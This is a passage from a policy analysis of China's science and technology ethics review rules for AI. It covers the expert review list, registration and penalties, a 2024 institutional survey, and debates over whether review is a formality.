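A project to train a large general model that might help users break into computer networks or make a pathogen more dangerous needs committee approval, because it may pose risks to life, health and public order. However, such abilities do not appear in any of the seven entries on the expert review list.

The entry on decision systems comes closest to covering cyber risks. But it covers systems "for" (面向) settings with safety risks, which suggests that the system must be intended for such settings, and a general model is not built for any particular setting. The case for expert review is stronger if the laboratory builds an agent that attacks or defends networks without human approval. For biological risks, the first entry on the 2023 list covers research to synthesise new species with a major impact on human life and health. This would apply to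 a team that uses the model to help make such an organism, but is unlikely to apply to the people who trained the model.

The model might still go to an expert panel under the list's entry on public opinion, since a fluent general model can also write propaganda. That reason for review would be unrelated to the model's most dangerous abilities, and the panel could ask about cyber and biological risks but would not have to. If the laboratory offered the model to the public, filing might remove the need for panel review.

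The committee's task is difficult because it reviews a plan before anyone knows exactly what the trained model will be able to do. The application only has to cover the risks of the model's expected use. If tests during training reveal a dangerous ability, the project leader must report the change in risk, and the committee can suspend the work. The rules do not require the laboratory to run such tests, but a careful committee could make them a condition of approval.

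In 2023, Concordia AI thought ethics review might become an important tool for AI safety, depending on how strictly the authorities enforced it. Ethics review could most easily take on that role through the list. MIIT and MOST could add an entry for models with specified cyber or biological abilities, but they kept the 2023 wording when they issued the AI list in 2026.

### Registration and complaints

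Institutions must register their ethics committees and listed projects on MOST's national platform. They register a committee's membership, charter and working rules within 30 days of setting it up, and a listed project's plan and the results of its reviews within 30 days of approving it. By 31 March each year, they also submit a report on the committee's work in the previous year and another on their listed projects. Under the AI Measures, service centres register and report too, and MOST shares the AI entries with the other departments concerned.

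The platform gives officials a record of decisions that institutions have already made, and projects do not have to wait for an official to look at them. Projects outside the list need no entries of their own, which leaves a large gap in the record. The company with the hiring model would register its committee and submit the committee's yearly report, but the rules don't specify how much detail the report must include about any one project. A listed project that skips expert review because of filing should still appear on the platform, since the exemption doesn't remove the duty to register. If institutions comply, officials could use the platform to count how often companies rely on the exemption.

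Complaints could reveal some of what the platform misses. Article 46 of the 2023 Measures lets any organisation or person report a violation to the institution, the province or the ministry. At the institution, the ethics committee receives the complaint and helps investigate it, even if it concerns a project the committee approved. The AI Measures require authorities and institutions to keep channels open for such reports. Neither text sets a deadline for a reply or protects employees who report their employer.

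### Investigations and penalties

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lists the violations by institutions and researchers:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging or altering an approval document
- starting a listed project without passing both reviews
- starting any other project without the approval it needs
- going beyond what the committee approved
- interfering with a review
- breaching the Measures in any other way

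Under Article 48, committees and their members are liable if they show favouritism, abuse their powers, neglect their duties or use falsehoods to help an institution get approval. A committee that approves projects with little scrutiny could be in breach. However, an investigator would have to distinguish neglect from lenient judgment, and the review criteria contain no thresholds for doing so.

The institution investigates suspected violations first. If the institution or its head is the suspect, the department above the institution investigates under Article 49, or the provincial science department does if there is no such department. Under Article 50, provinces and ministries supervise these investigations and organise the handling of major cases. For state-funded projects, Article 51 also involves the body that manages the funding, which investigates under its own project rules.

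Articles 47 and 48 leave punishment to the authority with jurisdiction, under existing laws, regulations and other provisions, and set no fines themselves. They also state that violators bear civil liability for any damage and criminal liability for any crime, as they would without the Measures.

The draft of the AI Measures, in CSET's translation, named only the Science and Technology Progress Law as a basis for penalties. Article 32 of the final text adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each law punishes breaches of its own duties, so the longer list is less tough than it looks. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's previous year's turnover for serious violations. The company with the hiring model could face such a fine if it had collected the CVs unlawfully,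 but the article would give the regulator little basis for one if the company had obtained them lawfully and only skipped the ethics review.

Article 112 of the Progress Law, which covers research that violates science ethics, is the most relevant provision when researchers skip a required review. Authorities can order the researchers to correct the violation, end the project, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation, impose other legal penalties, and temporarily bar those responsible from state-funded research and from applying for related research licences. These sanctions could end a university scientist's career. A private AI company that takes no public money and needs no research licence has much less to lose, and it could argue that skipping review doesn't by itself make a harmless project a violation of science ethics.

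## What institutions have done and whether the review works

In mid-2024, about half a year after the 2023 Measures took effect, hospitals had ethics committees and most companies did not, according to a survey of 313 institutions by the China National Center for Biotechnology Development. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) report the results in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, published in *Chinese Medical Ethics*. Wang works for the center, and Xia and Ge work for an institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, one of the ten bodies that issued the Measures.

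### The survey of 313 institutions

The centre surveyed institutions that had worked on biomedical and population health projects under China's National Key R&D Programme since 2016. Between May and July 2024, someone responsible for each institution's ethics committee or ethics office filled in one questionnaire. The centre received 386 questionnaires, and the researchers then removed duplicates and institutions working outside the main fields of ethics governance, such as medicine, the life sciences and AI.

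| Type of institution | Surveyed | With a committee | Committees with fewer than seven members | With a committee of at least seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other health institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 0 | 53 (100%) |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (86.9%) | 10 | 76 (76.8%) |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 9 | 47 (65.3%) |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19.1%) | 13 | 4 (4.5%) |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee that met the legal minimum of seven members. Not all of the other 85 were breaking the rules, because a company needs its own committee only if its research is sensitive, and it can commission another institution's committee. 周 and colleagues explain that drug companies leave most of their ethics review to the hospitals they work with, which concentrate on clinical trials. The 13 undersized committees are harder to excuse, because the seven-member rule is easy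 to check. About three quarters of the companies that had set up a committee did not meet it.

Of the 313 institutions, 299 (95.5%) told the researchers that they actively assess the risks of their research. Five companies did not, so at least 67 companies were assessing risks without a committee of their own. Since 47 companies had written ethics rules, at least 37 were assessing risks without written rules. The companies with rules generally had none on risk assessment, since most of their rules dealt with human subjects or laboratory animals.

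These answers may still be honest. The 2023 Measures ask the project leader to assess risks before a committee sees the project, and Xia and colleagues counted several activities as assessment, including a check before the project starts and a plan for emergencies. A manager who thinks through what could go wrong might reasonably answer yes, even if nobody independent reviews the result. The 95.5% figure is therefore poor evidence that ethics review takes place.

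About 82% of institutions had held training, but it was mostly lectures and the study of official documents, with little practice in reviewing cases. More than 30% of the companies had never held any. On field visits, the researchers heard about a shortage of qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in follow-up.

The figures probably make the institutions look better than they are, because respondents were describing their own work to a national centre and their employers had all won state grants. The survey took place six to eight months after the Measures took effect, and many companies may have set up committees since. It is less informative about AI, because the researchers chose the sample through biomedical grants and do not report AI developers separately. A start-up that has never dealt with a hospital may know less about ethics review than these companies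 did, while a large technology company with its own lawyers may know more. The published results also do not show how often a committee changed or rejected a project.

### What is known about AI developers

周 and colleagues (2024) found that some companies outside medicine had set up ethics committees, but described ethics review and supervision as almost nonexistent at most companies in AI, big data and synthetic biology. They also said that some institutions knew about the duty and deliberately avoided it. The three are specialists in medical ethics and give no count of AI companies, so their account is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it is consistent with the survey.

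Yang and Du (2025), two philosophers at Tongji University, write in *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理* that many technology companies have announced AI ethics committees, but there are few reports of how these work or what they achieve. They describe a widespread worry that some committees are a form of "ethics washing", the use of misleading claims to make a product or company look more ethical than it is. Most of the companies they name are American, such as Google and Microsoft. Their article gives a good reason to ask Chinese companies for evidence of what their committees do, but it doesn't show that any particular Chinese committee is ethics washing.

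Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, ran into the same difficulty. Companies disclosed little about their internal safety practices, so Concordia AI looked at their public commitments instead. In December 2024, an industry alliance announced that 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, had agreed to AI safety commitments. These are voluntary, and a company can sign them without submitting any project to an ethics committee.

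Universities and academies are easier to follow because they announce what they set up. In April 2026, the Suzhou research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a charter for its ethics committee. The charter requires people to apply for review before starting teaching or research projects that raise AI ethics issues. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had unveiled an academic ethics review committee and trial rules on using AI in research. The academy had co-signed the 2023 Measures almost three years earlier. These dates suggest that even well-connected state bodies have been slow to act, although other committees may have covered both institutions' projects in the meantime.

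### The missing record of decisions

The government probably knows much more than it has published. The user manual for MOST's registration platform, 中国科学技术信息研究所's *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), provides for users in the supervising departments, so officials could count the committees and listed projects that institutions have registered. But neither Xia and colleagues nor Concordia AI cites any totals from the platform.

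Concordia AI reports that 302 generative AI systems had registered with the government by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, but it gives no comparable number for ethics reviews of AI projects. Concordia AI, 周 and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues also describe no AI project that went to an expert panel, no AI proposal that a committee rejected, and no developer that the authorities punished for skipping review.

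Such cases may have happened without being published. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures requires openness about the rules and procedures of review, but not publication of decisions. A company has good reason to keep quiet about a product that its committee turned down. The authorities may also have dealt with violations privately, through a warning or an order to correct them. Without published cases, outsiders can't tell whether a committee is improving projects or approving everything.

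Local paperwork may not help much in judging whether the review works. In Chongqing, institutions send the science bureau an annual form with 13 counts, including the numbers of full reviews, simplified reviews, follow-up reviews, expert reviews, appeals, meetings and training sessions. The form has no line for rejections, required changes or suspended projects, so the bureau couldn't tell from the form alone how strict a committee was. The committee's own decision sheet does record the outcome, and has a box for suspending or ending a project that the committee had approved.

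### Provinces and pilot cities

Provinces started by recruiting experts. 周 and colleagues report that Sichuan's science department asked institutions to nominate people for a provincial pool of experts to carry out reviews. Candidates needed a senior professional title or a doctorate, a clean integrity record and a good knowledge of their field and its ethics rules, and the department preferred people with training or experience in ethics review. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had begun similar work by 2024. A province with a pool can assemble a panel quickly, but having one doesn't show that its experts have reviewed any AI projects.

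Under MIIT's 2026 pilot, the participating provinces are to go beyond building committees and service centres by writing more detailed rules, carrying out reviews and improving the system for reporting on them, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The reporting could eventually supply some of the missing numbers. MIIT also plans a national network to monitor AI ethics risks and warn the pilot cities about them.

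On 26 August 2026, vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that MIIT was organising AI ethics reviews and services in several cities. The report in the Chengdu newspaper 成都商报 does not give the number of committees, centres or reviewed projects. The six-month pilot was due to end around the end of November, so it is too early to treat the lack of results as a failure.

Supporting bodies are also still developing. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that two government-backed institutes plan standards on risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. A national science and technology ethics society, founded at Fudan University on 27 November 2026, will also work on standards, advice and training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote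 responsible innovation* (2026). The society, which carries out an instruction from 2022, may produce better reviewers in time, but it is an academic body with no evident power to make a company use them.

### Why critics call review a formality

周 and colleagues give the most concrete account of how review becomes a formality. Institutions want to meet the strict application deadlines of grant programmes, but their committees do not have time to examine the substance of an application, so they often just stamp it. Some projects get no substantive review even after winning the grant.

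In an article published in May 2024, 周 and colleagues describe this as existing practice, but the source they cite is a 2021 article on the supervision of state-funded research. They also complain that institutions care more about speed than quality and more about the first review than about follow-up, citing a study of 11 provinces published in 2023, before the Measures took effect. Because both sources predate the Measures, they can't show whether the Measures have changed these practices.

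The rules do little to break these habits. A committee can still approve a project in an afternoon, and the funder's deadline has not changed. A company without a grant faces similar pressure from its launch date. Follow-up review could catch what a hurried committee missed, but institutions have tended to neglect it.

周 and colleagues' criticism of self-reporting is stronger because it concerns the design of the Measures. They call it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report listed projects themselves, because researchers avoid reviews, deliberately or not, and badly managed institutions report late or not at all. The 2026 AI Measures kept self-reporting.

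Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that AI ethics review in China has become an empty formality because nobody has settled what it is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. In Zhao's view, a committee uses social norms that are not legally binding to judge whether a project is reasonable, and shouldn't be expected to act as a safety regulator.

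The undefined terms in the Measures and the lack of thresholds for bias or robustness support Zhao's diagnosis. They make it hard for a committee to know when its review is thorough enough, and hard for anyone to catch a careless one. But vagueness doesn't explain why 13 company committees had fewer than seven members, since the seven-member minimum is as clear as any rule in the Measures. Inexperience and weak supervision are better explanations. "Formality" is also the wrong word for most of the companies surveyed, because they had no committee.

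### Why it could be a real check

The best argument for ethics review is that it takes place during research and development, so a committee can demand changes early and stop a project later. Concordia AI pointed out in 2023 that such requirements were unusual among Chinese regulations. It also thought that the detail of the Measures would help enforcement. Detail does help with procedure, since an inspector can check the number of committee members or the date of a follow-up review, but it helps less with the judgements that matter most for safety, such as whether a model is controllable enough to build.

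Review also produces a written record. Yang and Du worry that ethics committees may be just for show, but they expect that mature ethics assessment and review could greatly reduce the gap between what companies and regulators know about the companies' products. An investigator looking into an accident could at least see which risks the company had written down and who had approved the project. The record would be useful even if the committee was lenient, as long as the application was honest.

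Hospitals show that Chinese institutions can set up committees when they have to. All 53 health institutions in the survey had one, and none of those committees was too small, but the survey reached only institutions with national grants. 周 and colleagues report that some private hospitals, blood centres and smaller clinics doing medical research still have no committee or don't train their committee members. Hospitals have also had many years of practice, and health, drug and science authorities can all inspect them. They are therefore a good precedent for AI companies only if the companies come under comparable supervision.

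Outside expert review of listed projects is a strength in principle, and it gives some backing to a committee member who has doubts about a project. Its effect depends on how many AI projects reach an expert panel, which is unknown, and on whether panels apply similar standards. 周 and colleagues expected standards to differ at first, so that some risky projects would pass while safer ones failed.

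Concordia AI said in 2023 that the Measures' effect would depend on strict enforcement. That still seems right, and there is little public sign that the authorities have strictly enforced them for AI. In its review of 2024, the Measures' first full year, Concordia AI found that the most notable developments in AI governance were national guidance and voluntary standards, although it counted science ethics as a separate part of the system. The 2026 pilot is the first large effort to put AI ethics review into practice, and its results will be better evidence than anything available so far.

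### Proposed remedies

Zhao would narrow the scope of review. Only institutions working in sensitive fields would have to set up a review committee, as distinct from a general ethics committee. Review would apply to new ways of using AI, projects with markedly abnormal ethics risks and, apparently, the work of "gatekeeper" technology companies. The authorities would consider the results alongside security assessments when deciding what measures to take.

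The first part of Zhao's proposal is close to existing law, which already requires institutions to have a committee if their research is sensitive. The 2026 AI Measures did not adopt the three situations, but they did connect ethics review with security controls. Under the Measures, filing can replace the expert review of a listed project, whereas Zhao wanted officials to consider the ethics and security results together.

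A narrower mandate would let scarce reviewers spend more time on the projects that need it. It would also let more projects escape review, because someone must still decide which risks are abnormal, and under the present system that would be the project leader. The gatekeeper category is the most promising part of the proposal because it depends on who the developer is. Officials can check that themselves, so a large laboratory could not avoid review by describing its model as routine.

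周 and colleagues wanted provinces to set up regional committees for small research institutes that can't sustain their own. The service centres in the AI Measures are a version of this idea that also covers companies. They also asked for more detailed guides, which the planned standards may provide, and for tougher penalties, which the AI Measures did not create. To spare institutions repeated inspections, they suggested putting supervision under a single line of national and provincial ethics commissions. The AI Measures instead gave MIIT the leading role for AI alongside MOST.

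They also note that comparable bodies in the European Union, Britain and the United States review high-risk research directly, and that the result helps decide whether a project gets funding. If Chinese funders required a substantive review after provisionally approving a grant but before paying it, there would be no reason to stamp forms at the deadline, though this would not affect AI companies that rely on private funding.

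More openness may be the most practical remedy for those companies. Xia and colleagues suggest holding public hearings and disclosing ethically sensitive projects, and Yang and Du want companies to show regulators and the public how they test their ethical safeguards. Companies would resist revealing unreleased products, but MOST could publish yearly totals from its platform without naming anyone. Chongqing could add lines for rejected, amended and suspended projects to a form its institutions already fill in.
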